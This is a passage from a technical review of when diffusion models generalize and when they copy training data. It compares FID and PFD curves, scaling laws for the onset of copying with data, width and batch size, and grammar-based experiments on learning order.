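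PFD also makes clear what the test with two separate training sets leaves out. Let a and b be the features of the images that two students produce from the same noise, and t those of the teacher's image. Then

½(‖a − t‖² + ‖b − t‖²) = ‖(a + b)/2 − t‖² + ¼‖a − b‖²

The left side is the students' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, which is all that Favero and colleagues could measure with CelebA. The remaining term is the error the students share, and computing it requires a teacher. Zhang and colleagues use this split to estimate the bias (the shared error) and the variance (the part that depends on the training set).

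### What the students did over 500 epochs

When Zhang and colleagues trained students on 64 or 4,096 images, the distance between student and teacher, measured by PFD, fell and then rose. With 64 images, the gap between held-out and training loss grew steadily throughout the run. With 4,096 images, the gap stayed near zero while the student approached the teacher and grew as the student moved away. The 4,096-image student, trained on 128 images per step, still generalized after about 2,700 steps (epoch 85) but no longer did after 16,000 (epoch 500).

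Because PFD measures distance from the true distribution, these curves support a stronger conclusion than the CIFAR-10 losses do. The student first moved closer to the distribution behind its training images and then away from it, and both changes appeared in the images it generated, not only in its denoising error.

Students could also move away from the teacher without copying. In a related comparison at the end of training, students trained on 64 images reproduced their training data, and those trained on 65,536 generated images close to the teacher's. Students trained on 4,096 images did neither. Their pictures were poor, although the colours and rough layout still matched what the teacher made from the same noise. Zhang and colleagues say the network lacked the capacity to memorize 4,096 images and had too few of them to generalize. Training may also have been too short. These students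 trained for 1,000 epochs, or about 32,000 steps with 4,096 images, whereas Favero and colleagues trained a network about nine times as large for 262,144 steps.

With 65,536 images, PFD fell, rose and fell again, which is a case of double descent. The training and held-out losses both fell throughout and stayed close together, so neither showed the rise. Copying is an unlikely cause of the rise, because the run lasted only 256,000 steps. After about as many steps with a quarter as many images, Favero and colleagues' much larger network had produced only 1% copies.

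The size of the rise depends on the features used to measure it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SSCD with DINOv2, the two falls remained but the rise between them nearly disappeared. They say SSCD responds more to coarse content and DINOv2 to fine perceptual detail. The student may therefore have drifted from the teacher in coarse content while its detail stayed about the same. Progress towards the teacher stalled for a while with both sets of features, but it is unclear whether the student got worse.

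### Disagreement over the course of FID

Marion and Wu trained a network of 92 million parameters on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, with 16 images per step. FID fell, rose and then fell again, and so did the sliced Wasserstein distance. Before the experiment, they had sketched the curves they expected from earlier papers. They predicted that FID would fall and then rise, as it did in Favero and colleagues' run, and as might be expected if a model first approaches the population score and then leaves it for the empirical score. The losses and the copy rate behaved as predicted.

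The curves measured against test images had the same shape as those measured against training images. This rules out the simplest explanation for the second fall, that copies score well because the reference set contains their originals. Marion and Wu describe the middle phase as one in which the training loss is already low but the generated distribution is far from the target.

The published curves come from experiments that differ in several ways at once:

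| Experiment | Training images | Parameters | Quantity | Course over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favero and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 16,384 | 0.5 billion | FID against 60,000 training and test images | Falls until about τ_mem, then rises |
| Marion and Wu, CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 92 million | FID against training images or 5,120 test images | Falls, rises, falls |
| Zhang and colleagues, teacher's images | 4,096 | 55.7 million | PFD from the teacher | Falls, rises |
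| Zhang and colleagues, teacher's images | 65,536 | 55.7 million | PFD from the teacher | Falls, rises or levels off, falls |
| Urfin and colleagues, CelebA | 2,048 | About 60 million or more | Held-out loss, with fixed training noise | Falls, rises, falls |

Reused noise explains the CelebA result. Diffusion models normally receive fresh noise each time they see an image, but Urfin and colleagues gave each of 2,048 grey faces eight noise patterns and reused them for up to two million steps. In their larger networks, the held-out loss reached a minimum after about 10,000 steps, rose, and later fell again. The loss on the training faces with fresh noise diverged from the loss with the fixed patterns, which shows that the networks were fitting those particular patterns. Reused noise cannot explain Marion and Wu's result, because they drew fresh noise at every step. Their held-out loss also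 did not fall a second time.

Urfin and colleagues also found that FID and the held-out loss can favour different models. They stopped networks of many sizes at the step where each had its lowest held-out loss. As model size increased, that loss decreased steadily, but FID still fell, rose and fell again. They conjecture that stopping each network at its best FID would remove the rise. If they are right, at least some of the networks reached their best FID and their lowest held-out loss at different steps.

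### What could reconcile the curves

The amount of training data is the most promising explanation for why Favero and colleagues' results differ from Marion and Wu's. Zhang and colleagues' student models trained on 4,096 images show that a model can move away from the population score without yet copying, and that its pictures can be poor in that state. A model trained on 2,048 images may pass through the same state and then start copying. FID would rise as the samples deteriorated and fall again as copies replaced them, because copies look like real photographs. Favero and colleagues' model trained on 16,384 images produced 1% copies at the end of its run, so training may have stopped while FID was still rising, long before it could fall again.

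Favero and colleagues' experiments could test this explanation. They trained models on 2,048 images for just as long, and copying went much further with small subsets. If the explanation is right, FID should fall a second time in those runs, but they published no FID curve for them.

The reference sets are a less likely explanation. Favero and colleagues' reference of 60,000 images includes the 16,384 training images (about 27%), but Marion and Wu found the same course with and without training images in the reference. The number of generated images may matter more. Marion and Wu matched it to the size of the reference set, so their FID against the training set uses only 2,048 samples, and the resulting bias could change as the generator changes. The sliced Wasserstein distance followed a curve of the same shape, which is evidence against this explanation. It is not decisive, because Marion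 and Wu computed that distance on the same Inception features and from only 2,000 generated images.

Model size and training settings also differ. Favero and colleagues used a network with more than five times as many parameters, trained it on eight times as many images per step, and applied dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network at each step to discourage overfitting. No one has varied these one at a time while recording FID from the first step until copying is widespread, so their effect on the shape of the FID curve is unknown.

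Marion and Wu tested one possible mechanism. Removing heavy noise determines an image's overall layout, and removing light noise determines its detail. A network might learn the first before the second, and the mismatch might make its samples worse for a while. Marion and Wu separated the training and held-out losses by noise level and found no meaningful pattern. They also mention two results that may be related to theirs. One is a curve for 1,024 faces published by Bonnaire and colleagues, who do not comment on its shape. The other is in *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* (Yamaguchi and Fukuda, 2023), which, according to Marion and Wu, links somewhat similar observations to a reduction in the dimension of what the model has learned.

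Two results don't fit the idea of a poor phase between generalizing and copying. Marion and Wu saw no second fall in similar experiments on ImageNet, though a run that never copied extensively would not be expected to have one. Zhang and colleagues' student trained on 65,536 images showed a second fall with no sign of moving towards copying, and that fall brought it closer to the true distribution.

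The difference in timing is harder to explain. Urfin and colleagues place the peak in Marion and Wu's distances at the onset of copying (τ_mem), which means samples were at their worst since the initial descent. Favero and colleagues found their lowest FID, and so the best samples of the whole run, at that same stage. Stopping a run too early could explain why a second fall in FID was not seen, but not why FID reached a minimum at τ_mem instead of a peak.

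## How data, model size and batch size shift the onset of copying

Experimenters study what affects τ_gen and τ_mem by running sweeps, which change one setting and keep the others fixed. The number of training examples has had the clearest effect so far. With more examples, copying starts later (τ_mem increases), while the time a model needs to produce good samples (τ_gen) hardly changes.

### From 128 to 32,768 faces

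Bonnaire and colleagues cropped celebrity photographs from CelebA to 32 by 32 pixels, converted them to greyscale, and built training sets of between 128 and 32,768 faces. Their network was a 4-million-parameter U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. At each step, SGD computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of images and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Momentum adds part of the earlier moves to each new one. Each batch held 512 images, or the whole training set if that was smaller. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 samples, counted copies with the ratio rule, and computed FID against 10,000 held-out photographs.

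For every n, FID fell to its lowest level after about 100,000 steps and then stayed roughly flat. The copy rate was zero at that point for the larger sets and began to rise at a time that depended on n. When Bonnaire and colleagues divided training time by n and each copy rate by its final value, the curves fell on top of one another and started to climb at about 300. For this network, therefore,

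τ_gen ≈ 100,000 steps and τ_mem ≈ 300 n steps

With 1,024 faces, copying should begin after about 307,000 steps. In that run, none of the samples were copies at 190,000 steps and 47% were at 1.62 million, which fits the prediction. With 32,768 faces, the formula gives an onset of about 9.8 million steps, nearly a hundred times τ_gen. The onset of copying coincides with τ_gen at n ≈ 330, and with fewer faces there is no generalization window.

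The figure for 32,768 faces is an extrapolation. Bonnaire and colleagues tracked copy rates for one to four million steps, long enough to observe an onset at 300 n steps only for sets of up to about 13,000 faces. They followed the losses on the largest set for 11 million steps, and the held-out loss was still close to the training loss at the end. If the linear rule held exactly at that size, the losses should have separated by then, because they separate before copies appear. The network may have been too small to memorize so many faces, which contain about 34 million pixel values, eight times the number of parameters.

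At a batch size of 512, if copying begins at 300 n steps, training has by then used each face about 154,000 times. Few developers would train for nearly that long, which helps explain why models rarely copy whole training sets in practice. Marion and Wu conclude that early stopping, together with the linear growth of τ_mem, largely explains why large diffusion models do not memorize their data.

### The same law with other constants

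The onset of copying grows roughly linearly with the number of training images, n, in different experiments. Favero and colleagues defined the onset on CIFAR-10 as the first step at which the gap between held-out and training loss exceeded a fixed threshold. A power law in n fitted the onsets well, with an exponent close to one. When they fitted the law using only sets of up to 2,048 images, it predicted the onset for 16,384 images to within 12% of the measured value. Marion and Wu divided training time by n and found that the curves for 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images then coincided before copying began.

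Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, tested the law on artificial images of 36 black or white pixels. They divided each image into groups of pixels, and every group had to contain an even number of black ones. A program can check this rule and look up each sample in the training set, so the experiment needs neither FID nor a similarity threshold. The onset, defined as the first step at which more than 10% of samples were copies, followed

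τ_mem ≈ 35 n^1.14

The onset grows slightly faster than in proportion to n, and doubling n multiplies it by 2.2. The onset was about the same for small groups, which make the rule easy to learn, as for groups so large that the network never learned the rule.

Favero and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, meaning they continued training the pretrained model on new data. They used subsets of different sizes and again found that the onset of copying was proportional to n, so the linear growth does not depend on starting from an untrained network.

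The constant in front of n varies a great deal:

| Experiment | Optimizer and batch size | Steps per training example at the onset | Passes over the data at the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnaire and colleagues, faces | SGD with momentum, 512 | About 300 | About 154,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, 4,096 artificial images | Adam, 256 | About 110 | About 29,000 |
| Favero and colleagues, 16,384 CIFAR-10 images | Adam, 128 | Less than 16 | Less than 2,048 |
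| Favero and colleagues, Stable Diffusion, 8,192 pictures | 16 per batch | Between 1 and 32 | Between 16 and 512 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are upper limits, because 1% of the samples were already copies when the run ended at 16 steps per image. For Stable Diffusion, the limits are the two checkpoints at which Favero and colleagues compared samples with training pictures. The definition of the onset also differs between rows, but this cannot explain such large differences. The networks differ in size and type. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, can also be much faster than SGD. When Bonnaire and colleagues compared the two on a simple artificial distribution, both τ_gen and τ_mem came after far fewer steps with Adam.

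The rule of 300 steps per image would therefore be unsafe to apply in another setting. For Favero and colleagues' 16,384 images, it would allow 4.9 million steps, but their model was already copying by step 262,144. Predicting the onset of copying requires measuring the constant on small training sets with the same network and settings, as Favero and colleagues did.

### Larger networks reach both times sooner

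Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the width of their network, which is the number of channels in its layers. They used base widths W of 16, 32 and 64, which gave about 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. Doubling the width halved both times:

τ_gen ∝ 1/W and τ_mem ∝ n/W

The product W τ_gen was about 3 million, so the narrowest network needed about 190,000 steps to produce good samples and the widest about 47,000. A wider network starts to copy earlier, but it also produces good samples earlier, and the ratio of the two times stays the same. The training set size at which the window closes therefore barely depends on the width, at least over this range.

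Bonnaire and colleagues summarize these results in a diagram with n on one axis and p on the other. It has three regions:

- When n is very small, the model is already copying by the time its samples are good.
- At intermediate n, the network could memorize the data but has not yet done so at τ_gen. Stopping in time gives samples that are both good and new. Bonnaire and colleagues call this dynamical regularization, because the limited training time prevents copying.
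- When n exceeds a threshold n*(p), the network is too small to copy at all. They call this architectural regularization.

The boundary of the first region depends on when training stops. For training stopped at τ_gen, 3τ_gen and 8τ_gen, Bonnaire and colleagues located the boundary by finding the smallest training set that gave no copies. If the linear rule is exact, these boundaries lie at about 330, 1,000 and 2,700 faces. With longer training, the boundary should approach n*(p), but they did not train long enough to measure it. They also say that three widths are too few to establish how the boundary depends on p.

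Larger models also copied sooner in other sweeps. Wang and colleagues found that networks with more layers both learned the rule and began copying earlier, while their smallest network produced almost no copies within a million steps. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* reports that the window before copying shortens as models grow, up to a certain capacity. This fits Bonnaire and colleagues' scaling, because halving both times also halves the number of steps between them. *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (2025) also reports more copying as n/p fell in U-Nets trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

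Marion and Wu trained networks of 3 to 201 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and used the sliced Wasserstein distance to measure the best fidelity each one reached before τ_mem. Larger networks started copying sooner but reached better fidelity before then. Adding training images also improved the best fidelity, but it delayed copying. Marion and Wu argue that the ratio of parameters to examples cannot explain generalization by itself, because enlarging the network and removing data both raise the ratio but have opposite effects on fidelity.

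Bonnaire and colleagues' τ_gen, the step at which FID stops improving, stays constant as n changes, but the quality reached by then can depend on how much training data the model has. Their model trained on 1,024 faces had an FID of 35 inside its window.

### When copying comes first

With very few examples, a network starts copying before it produces its best samples. Based on Bonnaire and colleagues' constants, a network trained on 128 faces begins to copy after about 38,000 steps but needs 100,000 to produce its best samples. Its FID is still falling when copying starts, perhaps partly because of the copies.

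Wang and colleagues' artificial images show the reversal more clearly, because a valid sample must obey a known rule. They defined the learning time as the first step at which more than 90% of samples obeyed it. This was about 1,000 steps for groups of two pixels, 10,000 for three and 100,000 for four, and adding data made little difference. Copying began at a time set mainly by n, so the network went through a period of generalizing without copying only if it learned the rule before then.

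For groups of six pixels, a network trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images memorized its data before it learned the rule, while one trained on 4,096 or more learned the rule. According to the formula above, copying begins at about 210,000 steps with 2,048 images and 460,000 with 4,096, so learning this rule presumably takes a number of steps between those two. More data helped by delaying copying until the network had learned the rule. For groups of nine or more, even the largest network failed to learn the rule within a million steps. The valid samples it produced late in training were mostly copies or satisfied the rule by chance.

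Favero and colleagues saw the same reversal with sequences generated by an artificial grammar. A model trained on 256 sequences produced valid ones only once it was copying its training data, whereas a model trained on 16,384 produced new valid sequences first. The minimum amount of data needed to generalize before copying thus depends on how hard the distribution is to learn, so the figure of 330 for small grey faces cannot be carried over to larger or more varied images.

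### How much a model copies

The linear law gives the time when copying starts, but privacy also depends on how much a model copies. Gu and colleagues had earlier studied this amount at the end of training. They defined a model's effective memorization as the largest training set size n at which at least 90% of its samples are copies, and estimated it by training on CIFAR-10 subsets of increasing size.

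They kept the number of passes over the data fixed, so a set twice as large received twice as many steps. The final copy rates were about 92% with 1,000 images, 61% with 2,000 and roughly 10% with 5,000. These results can still fit a τ_mem proportional to n, which requires only that all the models begin to copy after the same number of passes. When Marion and Wu rescaled time by n in their sweep, copying began at the same point for all their training sets, but the copy rate then rose more slowly in the larger ones, so more data both delays copying and slows its increase.

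Gu and colleagues also found that shrinking the images from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 raised effective memorization from about 1,000 images to about 8,000. Widening the network by a factor of 2.5 raised it to about 5,000, while adding layers raised it up to a point and then lowered it. Using images from fewer classes raised it slightly. Weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training, had little effect at low strengths, but at a strength of 0.05 it cut the copy rate for 2,000 images from 61% to 0.03%. Weight decay this strong may also prevent the network from learning the population score, so the low copy rate alone does not show that it is a good remedy.

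Gu and colleagues also found that class labels increased copying. Many diffusion models receive such a label along with the noisy image, so that a user can ask for a dog or a ship. With ten classes, random labels increased copying as much as true ones. With 5,000 images, increasing the number of random labels from 1 to 1,000 raised the copy rate from about 10% to over 90%. When each of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 had its own label, more than 65% of the samples were copies, whereas the same model without labels produced none.

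Random labels contain no information about what is in a picture, but they split the training set. For a given label, the weighted average that defines the empirical denoiser runs only over the images with that label. With 5,000 images and 1,000 labels, that is about five images. With a unique label for each image, the average has a single term,

D̂(x; σ, label i) = yᵢ,

and the best output is the training image itself, whatever the noisy input. The network can then lower its loss by learning which image belongs to which label, without having to learn the sharp boundaries between neighbouring training images. A large labelled dataset can therefore behave like many small ones.

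Captions could have the same effect. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, using either the caption "a picture" for every image or a caption that also named the class. Updating all the weights of the image network gave these copy rates:

| Training images | Same caption for all | Caption names the class |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22% | 47% |
| 800 | 7.3% | 20% |
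| 1,000 | 2.9% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 0.06% | 0.21% |

Naming the class made the copy rate about two to four times higher, but using five times as much data reduced it by a factor of more than 200. The model copied far less when trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The researchers found no copies with the smallest matrices they tried, even with 400 images.

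These rates at first seem to conflict with Favero and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, in which Stable Diffusion reproduced some of its 8,192 training pictures. One possible reason for the difference is that each picture had its own caption, which could have acted like a unique label. Favero and colleagues also judged similarity with SSCD features, which can detect copies that the pixel-based ratio rule misses.

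### Batch size, learning rate and the best samples

Marion and Wu also varied the batch size and the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. They used the Adam optimizer throughout, with defaults of 2,048 images, 16 images per batch and a learning rate of 0.0001.

Raising the batch size from 16 to 128 made copying start after about an eighth as many steps. Smaller batches gave better fidelity before copying started. Marion and Wu connect this with theoretical work in which the randomness of small batches steers SGD towards flatter minima, where the loss changes little if the parameters shift. They note that this theory describes the end of training, whereas they saw the improvement partway through. A simpler possibility is that making more updates improves fidelity. If copying starts after the same number of passes through the data, a network trained on batches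 of 16 has made eight times as many updates by then as one trained on batches of 128. The sweep cannot separate the effect of the extra updates from that of the extra randomness.

Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0004 also improved the best fidelity. Copying began after fewer steps, but the number of steps fell by a smaller factor than the learning rate rose, so the network covered more total distance (steps times learning rate) before it began to copy. Training failed at rates much above 0.0004. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) found that the learning rate also affected the final model. A small two-layer network generated points close to its training data when trained at a low learning rate, but less so at a high one.

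### Does repetition cause copying?

An intuitive explanation for the linear law is that a model memorizes an image after seeing it a certain number of times. With more images in the training set, each one comes up less often, so copying takes longer. If c is the number of repetitions needed and B the batch size, this gives

τ_mem = c n / B

The alternative is that the number of steps matters and the number of repetitions does not:

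τ_mem = a n

Both formulas predict that the onset grows linearly with n when B is fixed, so most of the sweeps over n cannot distinguish them. Wang and colleagues plotted copying against how many times the model had trained on each image and suggested that updates per example determine the onset, but they trained all their diffusion models with the same batch size.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether repetition causes copying by using all n training images in every batch (B = n). Each step then uses every image once, so the repetition hypothesis predicts that copying begins after the same number of steps for any n. Instead, the onset grew in proportion to n for sets of 128 to 512 faces. By their constants, the model used each face about 38,000 times before copying began with the smallest set and about 154,000 times with the largest. They conclude that repetition is not the cause and that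 a larger dataset changes the loss itself, making it slower to fit.

Favero and colleagues varied the batch size directly, from 8 up to the full set of 128 examples, and found no change in the onset. Marion and Wu's result is the opposite, since an onset proportional to 1/B is what the repetition hypothesis predicts. The experiments differ in the following ways:

| Experiment | Optimizer | Batch size | Onset in steps |
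|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnaire and colleagues, faces | SGD with momentum, rate 0.01 | Full set, 128 to 512 | Proportional to n |
| Bonnaire and colleagues, mixture of two Gaussians | Adam, rate 0.0006 | Full set, 256 to 4,096 | Proportional to n |
| Favero and colleagues, small network, one noise level | SGD | 8 to 128, with n = 128 | Independent of B |
| Marion and Wu, CIFAR-10 | Adam, rate 0.0001 | 16 to 128 | Proportional to 1/B |

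The optimizer could account for much of the disagreement. Suppose that one parameter's gradient has an average of μ over the training data and a scatter of s between single examples. The gradient of a batch then has the same average μ and a smaller scatter, s/√B. SGD moves the parameter by the learning rate η times this gradient, so the average movement per step is ημ for any batch size. Adam also divides by the typical size of recent gradients, which makes the average movement roughly

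ημ / √(μ² + s²/B)

When batches are small and scatter dominates, this is close to ημ√B/s, so larger batches make more progress per step. Once B is well above s²/μ², the movement is close to η and larger batches no longer help. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) describes the same result for a simple noisy loss, using SignSGD, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Early in training, SGD's progress depended on the number of steps and not on B, while SignSGD sped up by a factor of √B up to a critical batch size.

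Experiments on language models show a similar difference between Adam and SGD. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a model of 160 million parameters on a fixed amount of text with different batch sizes. Adam did about equally well with batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences, even though it took a sixteenth as many steps with the largest batches as with the smallest. SGD did worse as batches grew. They measured how well the model predicted held-out text, so their results are about how fast it learns in general, not about copying.

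This account fits three of the four experiments in the table. Favero and colleagues used SGD, as did Bonnaire and colleagues in their experiment on faces, and batch size should not matter for SGD. Bonnaire and colleagues also tested Adam on an easy eight-dimensional problem, but with batches of at least 256 examples, which may already have exceeded Adam's critical batch size. Marion and Wu used Adam with small batches, where increasing the batch size should make copying start earlier.

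But the size of Marion and Wu's effect is still unexplained. Going from 16 to 128 images per batch should speed Adam up by a factor of at most √8, or about 2.8, but they observed a factor of about 8. Srećković and colleagues found that Adam's progress per step grew almost in proportion to batch size, but they raised the learning rate for larger batches, which Marion and Wu's default settings did not. The randomness of small batches might also delay copying further by making it harder for a network to fit the fine detail of the empirical score, but no experiment has tested this.

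Gu and colleagues varied the batch size from 128 to 896, keeping the number of passes fixed and increasing the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. The copy rate for 2,000 images rose only from 57% to 62%. This result does not settle the matter either, because larger batches meant fewer but larger steps, and the two changes may have cancelled out.

A direct test would repeat Marion and Wu's sweep with SGD on the same network and images, and extend their Adam runs to much larger batches. If the optimizer is responsible, the onset should not depend on batch size with SGD, and should level off at large batch sizes with Adam. Until someone runs this test, an onset measured at one batch size is a safe guide only for training at that batch size.

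## What models learn before copying begins

The quality of an early-stopped model depends on the order in which it learns and on when copying starts. This order is fairly consistent across experiments on images and on artificial data with known rules. Diffusion models first learn the mean and covariance of the data, then rules that link neighbouring parts of an example, and finally rules that govern the whole example. When training data are scarce, copying begins before the model has learned the rules for the whole example.

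### Means and covariances first

Suppose a network knew only the mean μ of the training images and their covariance. It could do no better than treat the data as a Gaussian cloud. Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, write the best denoiser for such a cloud as

D_G(x; σ) = μ + Σₖ [λₖ / (λₖ + σ²)] (uₖ · (x − μ)) uₖ

Here the uₖ are the principal directions of the data and λₖ is the variance along uₖ. The denoiser keeps the part of x that lies along directions where the data vary much more than the noise, and shrinks the rest towards the mean.

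For a standard normal variable on a line, μ is 0 and λ is 1, so the formula becomes x/(1 + σ²), the population denoiser from the example with two training points, −1 and +1. Those points have mean 0 and variance 1, so a network that had learned only their mean and variance would already have the population denoiser. Photographs are not Gaussian, but the example shows how a model in a Gaussian stage can generalize. A mean and a covariance contain little information about any one training example, and a modest sample is enough to estimate their main features.

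Li, Dai and Qu (2024), in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, looked for this stage by comparing a network's denoiser with D_G throughout training. The network had about 64 million parameters and was trained on 1,094 photographs of faces. At intermediate noise levels, where most of an image's visible content forms, the two denoisers grew more alike until epoch 841, when the network's samples strongly resembled those of D_G. After that, they grew less alike as the network moved towards copying.

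Wang and Vastola found a similar progression on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of human and animal faces. At low noise, the network's score first approached the Gaussian score and then moved slightly away from it, while its distance from the empirical score fell throughout. On handwritten digits, the network first resembled a single Gaussian and then mixtures of two and five Gaussians.

A falling distance from D_G is not strong evidence on its own, because almost any network that learns to denoise will become more like a reasonable denoiser. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) used a more direct test in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*. They trained a U-Net on grey CIFAR-10 images and measured its loss on real test images and on "clones", random images drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. A network that used any other regularity of real images should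 denoise them better than the clones. The two losses were equal for about the first 1,000 steps, after which the loss on real images became lower.

Linearity partly explains the Gaussian stage. The average squared error of a linear denoiser, D(x) = Wx + b, depends on the data only through their mean and covariance. Li and colleagues show that the linear denoiser with the lowest loss is therefore D_G, whatever the distribution of the data. A network whose output is still roughly linear in its input can do no better. They also found that the denoisers of models that generalize are closer to linear than those of models that copy. They do not explain why gradient descent keeps a highly nonlinear network near a linear function.

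D_G reproduces the overall structure of a trained model's images, but Li and colleagues found its samples clearly worse than the trained model's, especially on CIFAR-10. A model stopped during the Gaussian stage would have the same defects.

The Gaussian stage could also explain some of the agreement between models trained on separate sets of photographs. Li and colleagues computed D_G from 1,094 faces and from 35,000, and the two versions generated nearly identical images. Two networks that had learned only a mean and a covariance would therefore agree closely. Favero and colleagues whitened their CelebA images before comparing them, but this does not rule out the Gaussian explanation, because two models that turn the same noise into the same image agree with or without whitening. Their result shows that the models had learned something common to both sets of faces, but not how far this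 went beyond the covariance.

### Why other regularities take longer

Bardone and colleagues also analysed the order of learning in a model simple enough for proofs. The data are points in d dimensions that are standard Gaussian noise except along two hidden directions. Along the "stretched" direction, the data are Gaussian with variance greater than 1. Along the "coin-flip" direction, each point is randomly pushed a fixed distance one way or the other, and the noise is reduced to keep the variance at 1. The covariance therefore reveals the stretched direction but not the coin-flip direction.

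The denoiser has one neuron with a weight vector of length 1, and learning means turning this vector towards a hidden direction. Let α be the overlap between the two, which is 1 when they coincide. A random vector in d dimensions starts with an overlap of about 1/√d. Each training step then increases α by an amount proportional to

- α for the stretched direction,
- α³ for the coin-flip direction.

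With d = 100, α starts at about 0.1, so α³ is a hundred times smaller than α. The steps must also be smaller for the coin-flip direction, because the randomness of single examples would otherwise hide such a weak signal. Bardone and colleagues proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the network needs roughly d examples to find the stretched direction and at least about d³ to find the coin-flip direction. For d = 100, that means roughly a hundred examples for the stretched direction and at least about a million for the coin-flip direction.

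The theory predicts the correct order but far too long a delay. A grey CIFAR-10 image has d = 1,024 dimensions, so d³ is about a billion, yet the U-Net began to use more than the covariance after about 1,000 steps. Bardone and colleagues suggest that real images are easier to learn because their simple and complex regularities are linked. If the coin flip is correlated with a point's position along the stretched direction, the covariance contains some information about the coin-flip direction, and the network can find that direction with roughly d examples too.

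In this theory, every training step uses a new example, so the model has no fixed training set to copy. Explaining why copying comes late requires a different argument, based on eigenvalues.

### A grammar with known rules

Means, covariances and coin flips are far simpler than a face, in which the eyes must match each other and the whole must fit the pose. Favero and colleagues studied structure at several scales using the random hierarchy model, an artificial grammar that builds strings of symbols as a tree. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* also uses tree-structured data.

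A small grammar of this kind has two levels of rules:

| Level | Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | pq or rr |
| 2 | B | qr or pp |
| 2 | C | rq or qp |
| 1 | p | ab or ca |
| 1 | q | bb or cc |
| 1 | r | ac or ba |

Each string is generated from a tree whose root is A, B or C, chosen at random. If the root is A and its randomly chosen replacement is pq, the root has two branches, p and q. Replacing p with ab and q with cc then gives the string abcc. A model is trained only on these four-letter strings, without the hidden symbols A, B, C, p, q and r.

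A string can break the rules at either level. The string aabb fails at level 1 because no hidden symbol produces aa. The string bbbb passes at level 1, because q produces bb, but fails at level 2, because no root produces qq.

A grammar of this type is defined by four numbers. In the small example, each level has v = 3 symbols, each hidden symbol has m = 2 possible replacements, each replacement has s = 2 symbols, and there are L = 2 levels, so the strings have s^L = 4 letters. The grammar allows 24 of the 81 possible four-letter strings.

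### How much data each level needs

A model can infer the hidden symbols from context. In the small grammar, a string that starts with ab or ca can continue with ab, ca, bb or cc, but never with ac or ba. A model that detects this match can treat ab and ca as interchangeable, which amounts to discovering the hidden symbol p. Once it has p, q and r, it can look for patterns among them to infer the symbols higher in the tree.

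Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, found that diffusion models learn grammars in this way, and compared the process to word2vec, a method that groups words by the company they keep. The connection between distant parts of a string passes through more random choices, so it is weaker and takes more examples to tell from chance. Learning the rules up to level ℓ requires about

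n_ℓ ≈ v m^(ℓ+1)

training strings. Each further level multiplies the requirement by m. The formula describes how the requirement scales, so it predicts rough sizes and not exact thresholds. For the two grammars that Favero and colleagues used to study copying, it gives these values:

| Rules learned up to | v = 16, m = 4, L = 3 | v = 16, m = 3, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 256 | 144 |
| Level 2 | 1,024 | 432 |
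| Level 3 | 4,096 | 1,296 |
| Level 4 | – | 3,888 |
| Level 5 | – | 11,664 |

These numbers are small compared with the number of strings the grammars can produce. With s = 2, the three-level grammar allows 262,144 strings of eight symbols each. A fourth level would double the string length and raise the number of valid strings to about 17 billion, but the data requirement would rise only from 4,096 to 16,384. A model that learns the rules can therefore generate far more strings than it has seen.

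The number of training steps needed to learn a level is also proportional to v m^(ℓ+1), so it depends on the grammar and not on n. The number of steps before copying begins was again proportional to n.

### Three levels, from 256 to 16,384 strings

For the three-level grammar, Favero and colleagues trained networks of about 0.4 billion parameters on 256, 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 different strings. Because symbols are discrete, the noise in this kind of diffusion model replaces them at random, and the network learns to restore the originals. At each checkpoint, the researchers generated 1,024 strings and checked whether each one obeyed all the grammar's rules and whether it copied a training string.

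With 256 training strings, the model's error rate stayed high until τ_mem and then fell only because the model was copying those strings. With 16,384 strings, the error rate fell after roughly 4,000 steps, long before copying began. In between, the model's new strings obeyed the grammar and used the alternative rules with the right frequencies. With 4,096 strings, the number the formula requires, the error rate also fell below 15% before copying began, but the generalization window was shorter.

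A training set of 16,384 strings contains a sixteenth of all the strings the grammar allows, so even a perfect generator would produce training strings about 6% of the time by chance. The chance rate is lower for smaller sets, yet the share of outputs matching the training set rose far above 6% for them after τ_mem.

### Five levels and too few strings

The five-level experiment shows what an early-stopped model lacks. Favero and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter network on 1,024 strings of 32 symbols, a tenth of the number the formula requires for the whole grammar. By the formula, 1,024 strings are enough for levels 1 and 2, nearly enough for level 3, and far too few for levels 4 and 5.

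Errors at levels 1 and 2 fell one after the other early in training. Errors at levels 4 and 5 stayed high until copying began, and then fell only because the model was reproducing complete training strings. Favero and colleagues call the state before copying partial generalization, in which short stretches of the output obey the grammar but are not consistent with each other.

No checkpoint in this run produces samples that are both new and fully valid. Before τ_mem, the model generates new strings with faulty global structure, and later it generates correct strings copied from the training set. Early stopping can preserve what a model has learned, but the model still can't learn rules that it has too few examples to infer.

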